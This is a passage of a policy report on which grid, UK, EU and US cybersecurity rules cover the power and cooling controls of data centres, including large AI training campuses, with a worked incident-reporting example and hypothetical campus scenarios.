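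In practice, a company has to comply only if it belongs on NERC's register, which sorts companies by function. The register includes generator owners, generator operators and transmission owners, but it has not included consumers. A data centre is a user of the power system in the ordinary sense, but Compute Law Blog notes that registration has historically depended on owning generation or transmission. As a customer, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle can draw more than a thousand megawatts without registering, while the owner of a single 25 MW generator on a high-voltage line generally has to register.

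A campus may also have its own high-voltage substation. The bulk electric system generally includes equipment at 100 kilovolts (kV) or above, but excludes lines that branch off from a single point and only serve customers. A substation at the end of such a branch is therefore excluded too. If power can flow through the campus from one part of the grid to another, the owner may have to register as a transmission owner.

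### When an on-site power plant counts

A data centre company that builds its own power plant may become a generator owner. The two main thresholds for a conventional plant, such as one with gas turbines, are a grid connection through transformers at 100 kV or above, and either a single generator rated above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or a combined rating above 75 MVA. One MVA is roughly one megawatt for this purpose.

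Generators on the customer's side of the electricity meter are excluded from the bulk electric system if they supply no more than 75 MVA to the grid after serving the customer's own demand and the site has a suitable arrangement for standby power from the grid.

A campus that needs 250 MW might build six gas turbines of 50 MVA each, connected at 138 kV. Each turbine is above 20 MVA and the total is 300 MVA, so the plant meets the size and voltage tests. When the campus runs at full demand, only about 50 MVA is left to export. If the company also has a standby contract with the local utility, the plant qualifies for the exception and nobody has to register it.

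Now suppose the computing halls open late, the campus needs only 150 MW for its first year, and the company sells the spare 150 MVA to the grid. That is twice the limit, so the exception no longer applies, and the plant's owner and operator must register even though the turbines and controllers are the same as before.

If a separate energy company owns and runs the turbines, that company registers rather than the data centre operator. If the campus has no connection to the grid, the plant is not part of the bulk electric system, whatever its size. An operator can therefore keep a large power plant outside the cybersecurity standards by never connecting it to the grid, even though the computing then depends entirely on that plant.

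Standby diesel generators normally stay outside too. A 500 MW data centre may have 200 of them, with a combined capacity far above 75 MVA, but each is small, connects at low voltage and serves only the building. The same is true of the batteries in the UPS.

Large batteries and solar farms have a lower threshold. NERC has created a second category of generator owner for equipment that connects through inverters, the electronics that convert direct current for the grid. The equipment must have a combined rating of at least 20 MVA and connect at 60 kV or above. According to Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, NERC asked FERC to apply a list of reliability standards to these owners from 15 May 2026. A 30 MVA battery that a campus uses to sell power at 69 kV could fall into this category. Its owner would have to register but would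 not take on the main cybersecurity duties, because the CIP standards apply only to facilities in the bulk electric system, which by definition excludes this equipment.

### What a registered owner has to protect

Registration does not extend the CIP standards to the rest of the campus. The standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, affect equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. At the six-turbine plant, these would include the turbine controls and probably the relays that protect the generators. The controller that starts the chillers for the server halls has no such effect on the generators, so the standards do not cover it, even if the same engineers look after both from the same room.

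The duties also depend on the plant's size. Owners sort their systems into high, medium and low impact, and a power plant generally reaches medium impact at 1,500 MW on one site. Most plants that serve a single campus are smaller. At low impact, the owner needs a plan for security awareness, physical access, network access, incident response, portable devices such as laptops and USB sticks, and remote access by vendors. The vendor access requirement became mandatory in April 2026. A stronger version of the low-impact standard, CIP-003-11, adds checks on the identity of remote users and measures to detect malicious traffic. NERC submitted it in December 2024, and FERC (2026) took it up in March 2026.

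These requirements are modest, but a colocation company with no power plant faces no federal equivalent. On a campus with a registered plant, an outside auditor may check who can log in to the turbine controls but have no reason to look at the UPS that the turbines feed.

### What NERC and FERC did about large computing loads

Regulators have recently begun to treat data centres as a risk to the grid in their own right. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia caused a brief drop in voltage. The grid's protection cleared the fault normally, but the voltage drop caused data centres across the area to disconnect. Demand on the grid run by PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC, fell by almost 3,800 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to PJM figures in Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability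 requirements*, reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

Sudden loss of demand is dangerous because generators keep producing power that nobody is using, which pushes up voltage and frequency. PJM brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes, while a NERC standard allows 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. The chair of its operating committee said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnected too early. For the data centre operators, though, the controls had worked as intended by moving the servers to batteries, and customers probably noticed nothing.

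FERC (2026) had already ordered NERC on 16 July to file reliability standards for "computational loads" by 31 December 2026, together with criteria for who must register, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. Those criteria will determine which companies must comply (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, 2026). The order placed no immediate requirements on data centres.

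NERC's draft of 1 April would have covered sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kV and have over 1 MW of IT load, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). In August NERC narrowed the criteria by raising the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. It also split the Computational Load Entity category into Computational Load Owners and Computational Load Operators, which is sensible because an investor often owns the plant and another company runs it.

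The voltage threshold could matter as much as the size threshold. CyrusOne's 58.4 MW building in Aurora, Illinois, would meet the size threshold once fully built out. It would have to register if it connected to the grid at 138 kV, but not if the local utility supplied it at 34.5 kV.

NERC's proposals passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC submitted them to FERC, and PJM submitted its own proposals separately (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). *NERC Computational Load Standards*, a presentation from Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, estimates that FERC will approve NERC's package in the first quarter of 2027. Data centres therefore still had no binding duties under the package in early December 2026.

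NERC (2026) lists three new standards. CLO-001 covers grid connection, studies and the data engineers need to model the site. CLO-002 covers operational data and communications with grid operators. CLO-003 covers disturbance monitoring and the coordination of protection settings. CLO-003 will directly affect a site's power controls, because protection settings determine the voltage at which the site disconnects. A later standard is to cover how data centres must behave during a disturbance.

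None of the three is a cybersecurity standard. An operator could coordinate its relay settings with the utility as CLO-003 requires and still leave the manufacturer's default password on the relays. Registering as a Computational Load Owner would not automatically bring the company under the CIP standards either, because each of them lists the types of company it applies to. NERC and FERC would have to extend those standards to Computational Load Owners.

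There is a reasonable case for extending the grid's cybersecurity standards to data centres. In the July event, about 3,800 MW of demand disappeared because of settings in many separate buildings. An attacker who took control of a widely used UPS monitoring service might be able to cause a similar loss deliberately, when the grid was already under strain. The case is strongest for equipment that can disconnect a large site, such as switchgear and UPS controls. It is much weaker for cooling, because a hall takes time to overheat and its demand usually falls more gradually. Even a broad extension of the standards might therefore exclude chillers.

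NERC's other main step was an alert to transmission companies and others that run the grid, with answers to 33 questions due by 3 August 2026. NERC (2026) called its recommendations "Essential Actions" but said that no company would face a penalty for not taking them. The alert affected data centre owners indirectly, when those companies asked them for technical data.

FERC has also been working on how large loads connect to the grid, how to plan for them and who pays. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider rules for loads above 20 MW, according to FERC. That December FERC ordered PJM to reform its terms for data centres that share a site with a generator, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. In June 2026 it told six regional grid operators to respond on five categories of reform by 17 August, as Linklaters'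 *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* explains. These proceedings could make on-site power plants more common, and so bring more data centre companies onto NERC's register as generator owners. They do not deal with the security of a customer's controls.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

States can regulate data centres too. The most important example for power systems is Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The Act mainly concerns customers that want at least 75 MW of power. Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT).

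When ERCOT has to cut off customers in an emergency to save the grid, data centres and other large "non-critical" consumers must accept curtailment, according to Utility Dive. In a separate voluntary programme, ERCOT can pay large consumers to reduce demand or switch to backup generation. The Act also introduced study fees, cost-sharing rules, and disclosures by companies that want to connect. In March 2026 the state's utility commission published a draft rule on connection standards. Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* expected the rule to impose substantial financial obligations on developers.

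Texas has taken almost the opposite approach to the UK, where critical status helps protect data centres from rolling blackouts. In Texas, large data centres are among the first users expected to give up power when homes and hospitals are short of it. Both policies are defensible. Data centres usually have their own generators, unlike most patients on ventilators at home, but an outage at a data centre can also disrupt a hospital that depends on it.

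A data centre with an on-site generator can still be curtailed. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the Texas utility commission, in the first case of its kind, ruled on 24 July 2026 that the cut can exceed the capacity of the generator paired with the site. A 300 MW data centre beside a 200 MW generator could therefore have to cut its demand by more than 200 MW.

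An operator in Texas therefore needs backup power and controls that can reduce demand quickly and reliably. Under Senate Bill 6, any equipment this requires is to be in place before a new large customer connects. That equipment may add another way for an outside signal to switch off part of the site. The Act is a grid-reliability law and sets no general cybersecurity standard for the customer's equipment that receives the signal.

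## What would an operator have to do to its power and cooling controls?

The UK Bill and NIS2 do not specify how to protect a chiller controller. That detail is in other documents, most of them advisory. They set out broadly the same work: finding out which controllers the site has, limiting who can reach them, watching for unexpected changes, keeping good copies of their programs, and being able to run the plant by hand.

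### What binds and what only guides

Of the detailed documents, only the European Commission's regulation on NIS2 is law. ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) explains how to apply it. *EU cybersecurity agency opens consultation on draft NIS2 guidance*, a note by the law firm CMS, points out that ENISA's guidance has no legal force and is meant to help national authorities decide how to supervise companies. An operator therefore does not have to follow the guidance, but its regulator will probably take it into account.

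The nearest British equivalent is the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* has four objectives, which are managing risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them and limiting the damage, divided into 14 principles and 41 outcomes. An assessor judges each outcome with the help of a table of indicators. An organisation normally fails an outcome if any statement in the "not achieved" column is true of it, and normally needs every statement in the "achieved" column to be true to pass. Many outcomes also have a "partially achieved" column.

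Each sector's overseer decides whether to use the CAF and which outcomes matter most, a selection the NCSC calls a profile. Ofcom would have to make those choices for data centres. The NCSC is not a regulator and sets no pass mark. Its record of changes, *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025), dates the current version to August 2025, but overseers adopt new versions at their own pace. Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government* gave September 2026 as the planned start of councils' move to the current version.

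The most specific advice on controllers comes from recent joint guidance by government agencies. In August 2025, NCSC-NZ's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) introduced guidance on listing operational technology (OT). Agencies from seven countries, including the UK, the United States and Germany, then produced the NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, in September 2025, and the NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency, published in January. The agencies describe the contents of both as "goals rather than minimum requirements". CISA and the FBI co-signed them, but no general US federal rule requires commercial data centres to follow them.

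The general documents rarely mention building plant. The NCSC's CAF mentions power and cooling twice, once as items to record in an inventory and once as items to include in an incident response plan. It also warns twice against looking at IT without considering its links to OT. Its other outcomes concern "network and information systems". They apply to a chiller controller because it is such a system, but the assessor has to recognise that.

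The Commission's regulation has a similar gap. It names electricity, temperature and humidity control in its annex on supporting utilities, but never uses the terms "operational technology" or "building management system". Some of its network rules, such as those on email standards, have little to do with power and cooling equipment. ENISA's consultation draft, *Implementing Guidance* (2024), followed the annex's numbering, with utilities in one chapter and access control and asset management in others. A facilities manager who read only the utilities chapter would miss most of the advice on securing the cooling controls.

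### Listing the controllers

To achieve the CAF's outcome on assets, an operator needs an up-to-date inventory of everything relevant to the secure operation of its systems, with someone responsible for each item. This outcome has no "partially achieved" column, so an incomplete inventory normally means failure. Compiling the inventory is a big job at a large site. In the power distribution design described at the start, 40 MW of computing needs 16 generators, 64 UPS modules and 192 distribution units, not counting cooling equipment.

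The European Commission also requires a complete and accurate inventory, with a traceable record of changes, and suggests including each item's location, owner, last update and end of life. IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance on how OT can build a ‘definitive record’* (2025) cites a survey in which only 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners said their organisation had an inventory programme. The respondents did not all work in data centres, so the figure is only a rough indication.

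In the joint guidance, the NCSC calls for a "definitive record" that lists the parts of the system and shows how they connect and how staff have configured them. An engineer can build one from design drawings, controllers' project files and conversations with the people who maintain the plant, who often know about undocumented changes. CISA (2025) also mentions software bills of materials, in which manufacturers list the components inside a product. These could reveal that UPS units from two brands contain the same faulty communications software.

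Listening passively to existing traffic is a safer way to identify devices on the network than scanning for them, the usual IT shortcut. The NCSC warns that scanning can freeze or crash old controllers, so a scan of the cooling network in hot weather might cause an outage. If a scan is necessary, the manufacturer should validate the method, and staff should run it in a planned maintenance window. The finished record also needs protection, because it would help an attacker plan.

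### Separating networks and admitting vendors

An operator can partially achieve the CAF's outcome on resilient design if its building controls share the company network but sit behind a buffer zone. To achieve it fully, the operator must run the controls on separate infrastructure with its own user accounts, so that a stolen office password does not open the building management system (BMS). In either case, staff should not be able to read email or browse the web from a computer that controls the chillers.

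The NCSC's connectivity principles go further and recommend that monitoring and business software, such as energy and capacity-planning tools, should be able to read data from the plant but not control it. The NCSC suggests copying the readings to a server in the buffer zone and letting other software query that copy. Tenants who want live temperatures could query the copy too. For the highest risks, an operator can install a data diode, a device whose hardware physically allows data to flow only outward.

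Vendor access is harder to restrict because some vendors do need to send commands. The NCSC recommends a single shared gateway instead of a separate private connection for each vendor. A chiller engineer would log in to the gateway with more than a password, and the gateway would relay the session only to the chillers. Staff would open the connection for each job and close it afterwards. The NCSC notes that without such limits, a contractor who connects to one device on an undivided network may be able to reach all the others.

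This fits the Commission's rule that service providers connect only on request and for a set period. The CAF requires time-limited rights for outside support only for an "achieved" rating on its privileged users outcome, so a British operator could leave a vendor's account open all year and still be rated "partially achieved". Unrestricted or unmonitored supplier access would fail a separate outcome on the supply chain.

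The gateway can't protect equipment that has another external connection. Vendors sometimes fit devices with a 4G modem for their own convenience, and an operator may not know it is there. The NCSC advises checking for modems, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi before installation, and asking the vendor to use the gateway instead.

### Watching for changes and running by hand

Cooling controls are easier to monitor than an office network because the same controllers exchange the same few commands all day, so an unusual command stands out. Some monitoring tools can distinguish a command that reads a temperature from one that changes a setting. The Commission wants operators, where appropriate, to log changes to critical configuration files and "environmental events", which would presumably include a data hall overheating.

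Suspicious changes are harder to spot during maintenance, when engineers legitimately change settings and monitoring staff may switch off some alerts to avoid false alarms. The NCSC advises telling the security team about planned work, checking that the work is genuine and turning the alerts back on afterwards. In many companies, the facilities and security teams would need to share a calendar to do this, which costs little but is easy to neglect.

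Operators also need copies of each controller's program and settings. The Commission's regulation requires backups to include configuration data and to be kept off the network they protect, far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site. The CAF's outcome on backups also covers software, equipment and knowledge, and calls for regular tests. Operators could test a copy by loading it onto a spare controller and checking whether it starts the pumps. They should keep several generations of copies, since the newest may include an intruder's changes. Backups also preserve existing mistakes, so restoring the generator program at Google's UK site would have restored the flaw that caused the outage.

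The last protection is being able to run power and cooling without the controllers. The NCSC recommends a tested procedure for manual operation and a plan for isolating the OT from outside connections. The isolation plan should account for vendor contracts, because a vendor that normally works remotely may have to send someone to the site. The CAF's outcomes on response and recovery also require backup arrangements that staff can activate easily, even if the service then runs at a reduced level.

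Manual operation is easy to include in a plan, but it is hard to staff because somebody has to reach the pumps, know which valves to open and keep checking the temperature for hours. Two engineers on a night shift might manage this in one hall but not in four, and an exercise held at noon with the whole team would not reveal the problem.

### One intrusion under three sets of rules

Suppose a large colocation company owns a 40 MW data centre and runs its plant. At 14:00 on a Tuesday, an intruder changes the cooling settings. Hall A overheats, and its servers are off from 14:30 to 15:40. In hall B, engineers switch the pumps to manual and keep the temperature within the agreed range. At 16:00 they discover that nobody had authorised the change.

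The table assumes that the UK Bill is in force with its reporting rules as introduced, the relevant EU country has put NIS2 into national law, and CISA has adopted its 2024 proposal under CIRCIA. Today, the British operator and most American ones would have no such duty to report.

| | UK Bill | NIS2 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | The colocation operator | The colocation operator | The operator, if it exceeds CIRCIA's size limit |
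| To whom? | Ofcom, with a copy to the NCSC | The national incident response team or regulator in the country with jurisdiction | CISA |
| By when? | First notice by about 14:30 on Wednesday, full notification by 14:30 on Friday | Early warning by about 15:30 on Wednesday, fuller notification by about 15:30 on Friday, final report within a month of that | By 16:00 on Friday |
| Is hall A's shutdown enough? | Probably, but ministers have yet to define "significant" | Yes, it lasted more than an hour | Probably |
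| What if staff had saved both halls? | Probably reportable, because the incident "could have had" a significant impact | Reportable because of the intrusion | Unclear, because the proposal depends on substantial actual effects |

The deadlines differ because the clocks start at different moments. Under the UK Bill, the clock starts when the operator first becomes aware of the incident, which is probably no later than the shutdown. Under NIS2, it starts when the operator is reasonably certain that the incident is significant, which is about 15:30, when hall A's shutdown passes the one-hour limit. Under CIRCIA, it starts when the operator believes it has a reportable incident, which it could hardly have believed before 16:00 because CIRCIA concerns unauthorised acts. A listed American operator would also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident was material.

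Hall B needs no separate report, because one intrusion affected both halls. Its near miss would matter only if hall A escaped too. Reporting a near miss is normally voluntary under NIS2, but the operator would have to report this one because it suspects an attack and the altered settings are data connected with the service. The deadlines would then run from 16:00, when the engineers discovered the intrusion. If a technician had instead mistyped the settings and colleagues had saved both halls, the operator would probably have no duty to report under NIS2, though the UK test might still apply.

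Other companies may have to report as well. A cloud provider that rents space in hall A has its own, less strict test under NIS2. A partial outage meets that test only if it lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5% of the provider's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is fewer. A provider that moved its customers' work to another site in time might have nothing to report. If the intruder had also tampered with the systems of a vendor that manages the cooling remotely, the vendor might have to report as a managed service provider. Authorities in three countries could then receive separate reports about the same chiller incident.

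The tenants in hall B might not be told about the incident, because the UK Bill requires the operator to inform only customers whom it has probably harmed, and their hall stayed cool. They would surely want to know that an intruder had reached their cooling controls, but they would need a term in their contracts to guarantee that the operator told them.

### Controllers that nobody can update

Much of this equipment will outlast its manufacturer's support. The NCSC advises operators to treat obsolete devices as untrusted. It also counts new software as obsolete if it runs on an obsolete operating system, so this would include a BMS with a modern interface on an old version of Windows. The NCSC uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for cases where an operator chooses not to install available updates. The Commission's regulation allows that choice if the operator records good reasons,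 but the controller remains just as vulnerable without the updates.

Operators usually protect an old controller by putting it in its own small section of the network, behind an up-to-date gateway that passes only the necessary commands and logs them. They can replace the gateway without stopping the chillers. Under the CAF's outcome on vulnerabilities, an operator using this kind of temporary protection can be rated "partially achieved" if it is moving to supported technology. An operator with no replacement plan would normally fail.

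The NCSC regards such protection as temporary and wants a date for replacing the device. A cooling controller may realistically have to wait until the next major refurbishment, since replacing it can mean rewiring sensors and retesting the whole plant. Operators can better address the problem when they buy the equipment. For critical components, the Commission requires purchasing processes to cover security updates for the product's whole lifetime, or its replacement once support ends.

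### Plant that contractors run

Contractors' devices are a harder problem under the CAF. An operator normally fails the outcome on secure management if anyone maintains the relevant systems from a device that isn't "corporately owned and managed". Read literally, this includes a chiller engineer who plugs a laptop into the controller. The phrase presumably refers to the operator's own devices, though a large contractor could argue that its laptops are corporately managed too. An operator could avoid the argument by keeping a maintenance laptop on site with the manufacturer's tools installed, if the manufacturer will license them.

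Contracts can also prevent an operator from taking precautions. In the NCSC's example, a supplier's contract demands remote access 24 hours a day, so the operator can't limit access to the duration of a job. The NCSC advises operators to remove such terms where possible, and otherwise to monitor what the supplier does and restrict it to the equipment it maintains. Operators probably monitor and restrict suppliers more often than they remove the terms, because a small colocation company may have little bargaining power with the only firm that can service its UPS units.

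The contractor may also be the only one who understands the plant. An operator normally fails the CAF's asset outcome if one or two people hold all the critical knowledge and nobody could take over from them. A company that has outsourced its cooling for ten years could easily be in that position and would find out when it first tried to switch to manual control without the contractor.

### Landlord and tenant with half the evidence each

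In the worked example, the landlord's records show when someone changed the settings, when the pumps slowed and what the engineers did. The tenants' records show how hot the servers became, when they shut down and which services stopped. A full account of the incident needs both. The NIS2 one-hour test depends on how long hall A was shut down, and a BMS clock that ran 15 minutes fast could make the result unclear. Both the CAF and the Commission's regulation call for synchronised clocks, but only within one organisation, so a landlord and its tenants would have to agree on a common time source themselves.

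The landlord may not know how serious a shutdown could be. The Commission treats an incident as significant if it could kill someone or considerably damage their health, and gives the loss of healthcare services as an example. If a tenant in hall A ran a hospital's prescribing system, a ten-minute shutdown might qualify. The Commission does not expect a company to gather information it cannot access, so a landlord that has never asked what its tenants do could reasonably miss this. A short list of tenants with safety-critical services would help far more than a longer incident report.

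Contracts are the main way to connect the landlord's and tenant's security duties. A cloud provider under NIS2 must, where appropriate, require its suppliers, including its landlord, to report incidents promptly and to accept audits or supply audit reports. The landlord must give customers a simple way to report suspicious events, so that a tenant who notices a hot aisle before the BMS raises an alarm knows whom to call. To achieve the CAF's supply chain outcome in full, an operator needs contracts that state each party's responsibilities.

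A useful contract would state who secures each piece of equipment. In an ordinary colocation hall, the landlord would secure the chillers, the UPS and the BMS, and the tenant would secure its own servers. Responsibility for the coolant distribution units that serve liquid-cooled racks is less obvious, because either party may own them and a vendor may monitor them. If the contract does not mention these units, each party may assume that another is changing their passwords.

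### How much is enough?

An operator that has done all this work still can't be sure it complies, because "appropriate and proportionate" is a matter of judgement and the NCSC designed the CAF to discourage box-ticking. Achieving all 41 outcomes would put an organisation well beyond basic security, so few regulators are likely to demand it from every operator.

A profile would reduce the uncertainty. Ofcom could, for example, require every data centre to fully achieve the asset and backup outcomes, accept partial achievement of network separation, and exempt small sites from threat hunting. The NCSC suggests that overseers base such targets on the kind of attacker an organisation should be able to withstand. The planned statutory code of practice could also help.

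Ministers have resisted putting more detail in the Bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records a February debate on amendments that would have made organisations report the part machine-learning systems played in an incident, and would have covered new kinds of failure even when someone averted the harm. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out one source of risk would give it undue priority. An MP withdrew the lead amendment. The issue matters to operators that let such software adjust their cooling. The CAF does address it in its outcome on secure design. To achieve that outcome in full, an operator has to limit what automated decision-making can do to essential systems. For a cooling system, that could mean a fixed temperature range that the software cannot override.

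In the meantime, operators can best defend their decisions by recording the reason for each one. The NCSC recommends a business case for every connection to the OT, stating why the site needs it, what a compromise could do and which senior person accepts the risk. These records do not make the cooling equipment any safer, but they let an inspector challenge the operator's reasoning. Other operators will probably learn how much is enough from Ofcom's first few inspections.

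## Do these rules reach frontier AI campuses?

These rules mostly do not reach frontier AI campuses, because the largest are in the United States. In the EU, a company could build one and have no NIS2 duties for its cooling controls, provided it used the site only for its own models and had no other regulated business. The UK Bill would make such duties much harder to avoid, but the UK does not yet have much frontier capacity.

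### Where the campuses are and who owns them

In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined 15,700 MW of power capacity for computing. The five largest, all in the United States, accounted for about 28% of that capacity. They were SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee (1,246 MW), Amazon's New Carlisle (1,037 MW), Oracle's Abilene (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). Earlier that month Epoch AI had put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, so these rankings go out of date quickly.

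Texas has 15 of the sites Epoch AI tracks, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The sites abroad include two in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States than inside it, so its selection rule does not explain the American lead. But Epoch AI relies partly on permits and company statements, which are probably easier to find for American sites.

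SpaceXAI and Meta develop their own models and own their campuses. At New Carlisle and Abilene, the listed owner is a cloud company, and the AI developer associated with the site (Anthropic or OpenAI) is its customer. The listed owner may not own the land or run the chillers, because Epoch AI groups buildings by a shared hardware owner or facility operator.

### Three campuses of 300 MW

This section uses three hypothetical campuses as examples, each with 300 MW of IT load. An AI company owns the *training campus* and uses it only to train its own models. A developer built the *leased campus* and leases all of it to one AI company. A cloud provider runs the *cloud campus* for thousands of customers. Real sites often don't fit these categories as neatly, since one facility can run many kinds of work at once.

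The table shows who would have to secure the power and cooling controls if the UK Bill were in force and the EU country concerned had put NIS2 into national law. No court or regulator appears to have decided a case like these, so several entries are inferences from the legal texts.

| | UK | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | The AI company | Probably nobody, unless the AI company has another business that NIS2 covers | Nobody |
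| Leased campus | The developer if it runs the plant, otherwise the AI company and perhaps both | The developer if it runs the plant, otherwise unclear | Nobody |
| Cloud campus | The cloud provider, under two regulators | The cloud provider | Nobody, unless federal customers require it |

The British column has the fewest gaps because 300 MW is far above both of the Bill's thresholds, so it doesn't matter whether a campus counts as an enterprise data centre. For the training campus, the Bill would go well beyond European protections, although Gowling WLG expects it to make British protections match them.

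The owner of the training campus would have only a weak argument that the definitions exclude it. In the Bill as UK Parliament published it on introduction, a data centre houses equipment used to provide "information technology services", and the owner could argue that a cluster that only trains models provides no service to anyone. However, the enterprise category exists for companies that serve themselves. In its explanatory notes, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) describes enterprise sites as those that serve their owner's "own undertaking only".

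The cloud provider would answer to Ofcom for the building and to the Information Commission for the cloud service, and both duties would cover the same chiller controller. Some in the industry asked MPs to exclude data centres that a company runs as infrastructure for another regulated service, but the Bill as introduced has no such exclusion. Until the Bill takes effect, the cloud provider is the only one of the British companies with a duty, under the existing NIS Regulations.

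In the EU, the training campus fits NIS2's exclusion for in-house data centres, but the exclusion helps only an owner with no other business on the NIS2 list. Several of the largest AI developers have a listed business, including Meta with its social networks and Google with its search engine. Each must protect the systems it uses for its operations, which on the natural reading would include the controls at a European training campus. The table's "probably nobody" therefore applies to a company that does little except develop models.

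None of the American owners has a general duty to secure these controls. If a campus has a large grid-connected power plant, NERC's cybersecurity standards could apply to the turbines but not the chillers. Federal customers could impose requirements on the cloud provider only for the halls their systems use.

### Is a campus still in-house if the public can buy the models?

The answer makes no difference in the UK for a campus of this size, but in the EU it could determine whether the training campus comes under NIS2.

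A company's campus probably counts as in-house even if the company sells the models it trains there, because this part of NIS2 depends on who receives the data centre service. People who buy access to a model get text or code, not the use of the building's space, power or cooling. A carmaker's design computers are in-house for the same reason, even though the public buys the cars. If selling the product were enough to end the in-house exclusion, hardly any company would qualify for it.

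The in-house exclusion can end when an owner lets another company use its machines. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, and Anthropic uses it. Had SpaceXAI built it in France for its own models, the exclusion would probably have applied at first and ended when Anthropic started using it, even though the chillers and their controllers stayed the same. An operator could easily overlook this change, because it happens in a commercial contract that the facilities team may never see.

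Moving the campus into a subsidiary, perhaps to borrow against it, might end the exclusion as well.

### Does selling access to a model make a company a cloud provider?

If it does, the training campus loses most of the benefit of the EU exclusion. This is the most important of the open questions because many AI companies earn their money by selling access to models.

The UK Bill defines a cloud service as a digital service that gives access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Customers must be able to use it remotely, on demand and without help from the provider's staff. NIS2 uses a similar definition, and its recitals include software as a service among the types of cloud service.

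Much of this describes a model that developers reach through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests automatically. Customers connect from anywhere, many of them share the same chips, and the provider assigns more chips as demand rises. The Bill's examples of computing resources include software as well as servers and storage.

The argument against classing an AI service as cloud computing is that the customer never obtains the computing resources. NIS2's recitals describe on-demand administration as the customer's ability to give itself computing capacity, such as server time or storage. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't do this. A business that reserves a fixed amount of model capacity, or pays to train its own version of a model, comes much closer. A company could therefore be a cloud provider for its business API but not for its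 consumer chatbot, even when both run on the same chips.

Members of the House of Lords were unsure as well. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the Bill's regulated digital services. According to the explanation UK Parliament published on 14 August, she wanted to test whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots. By 26 August Lord Clement-Jones had joined her, and UK Parliament recorded a broader version that also mentioned AI agents. Peers often table such amendments to get an explanation from the minister, so this one does not show that AI services are outside the Bill. Another of her amendments, in UK Parliament's *HL Bill 32—Running List 21 August*, would have removed the exemption for small companies where the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute found a risk to public safety.

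Under NIS2, a cloud provider must protect the systems it uses for its operations as well as those that deliver its service. An AI company that sold API access from rented servers in Ireland could therefore have to secure the cooling at its own training campus in Spain, even if no customer requests ran there. The British duty on cloud providers is narrower because it covers only the systems the service relies on, but the Bill's separate data centre duty would still apply to a British training campus.

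The cloud rules might also reach campuses abroad. The Bill would cover companies that provide cloud services in the UK wherever they are established, and NIS2 requires foreign providers to appoint a representative. If a cloud service handles British users' requests on servers in Texas, it relies on the chillers there, and a literal reading would extend the security duty to the chillers' control systems. This reading is untested and would be hard to enforce. British inspectors have no power to enter a plant room in Texas, and the European subsidiary that signs the customer contracts could argue that its American parent runs the campus and is only a supplier.

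### Landlord, tenant and power company

If the developer runs the plant, the leased campus resembles ordinary colocation. The operator is responsible for power and cooling in colocation, according to VIRTUS Data Centres' *Written Evidence to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Committee* (2026), so both the UK Bill and NIS2 would probably treat the developer as the operator. Even if the developer has only a dozen employees, the rent on 300 MW should easily put it above NIS2's financial thresholds for a large company.

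In another arrangement, the AI company rents the site from the developer and runs everything, including the chillers. The Bill describes an enterprise data centre as one that a company "owned or managed", which fits this kind of tenant. At 300 MW, the AI company would have the duty. The developer might have one too, because it still provides the physical structure.

NIS2 fits this arrangement less well. Its in-house exclusion covers data centres that a company both owns and operates, so it does not cover this tenant, which only operates one. That does not by itself make the tenant a provider, since it offers no data centre service to anyone else. The developer supplies the buildings, switchgear and chillers mentioned in the directive's definition, but it has no staff on site and may not even have a password for the building management system (BMS). The developer probably matches the definition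 better, although only the tenant could carry out the security duties.

The rules are harder still to apply when a separate company supplies the power. Suppose the developer runs the chillers and the UPS, the AI company owns the servers and the coolant distribution units beside them, and an energy company runs gas turbines next door. In the UK, the developer would have to manage the risk of an attack on the turbine controls cutting off its power, and would do so mainly through its contract with the energy company. Ofcom could regulate the energy company as a critical supplier only if losing the campus would matter nationally, which would be difficult to show for a site that only trains models.

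The energy company may also have its own duties under NIS2 in the EU or NERC's standards in the United States. The turbines could then be the only equipment on an American campus subject to mandatory cybersecurity rules.

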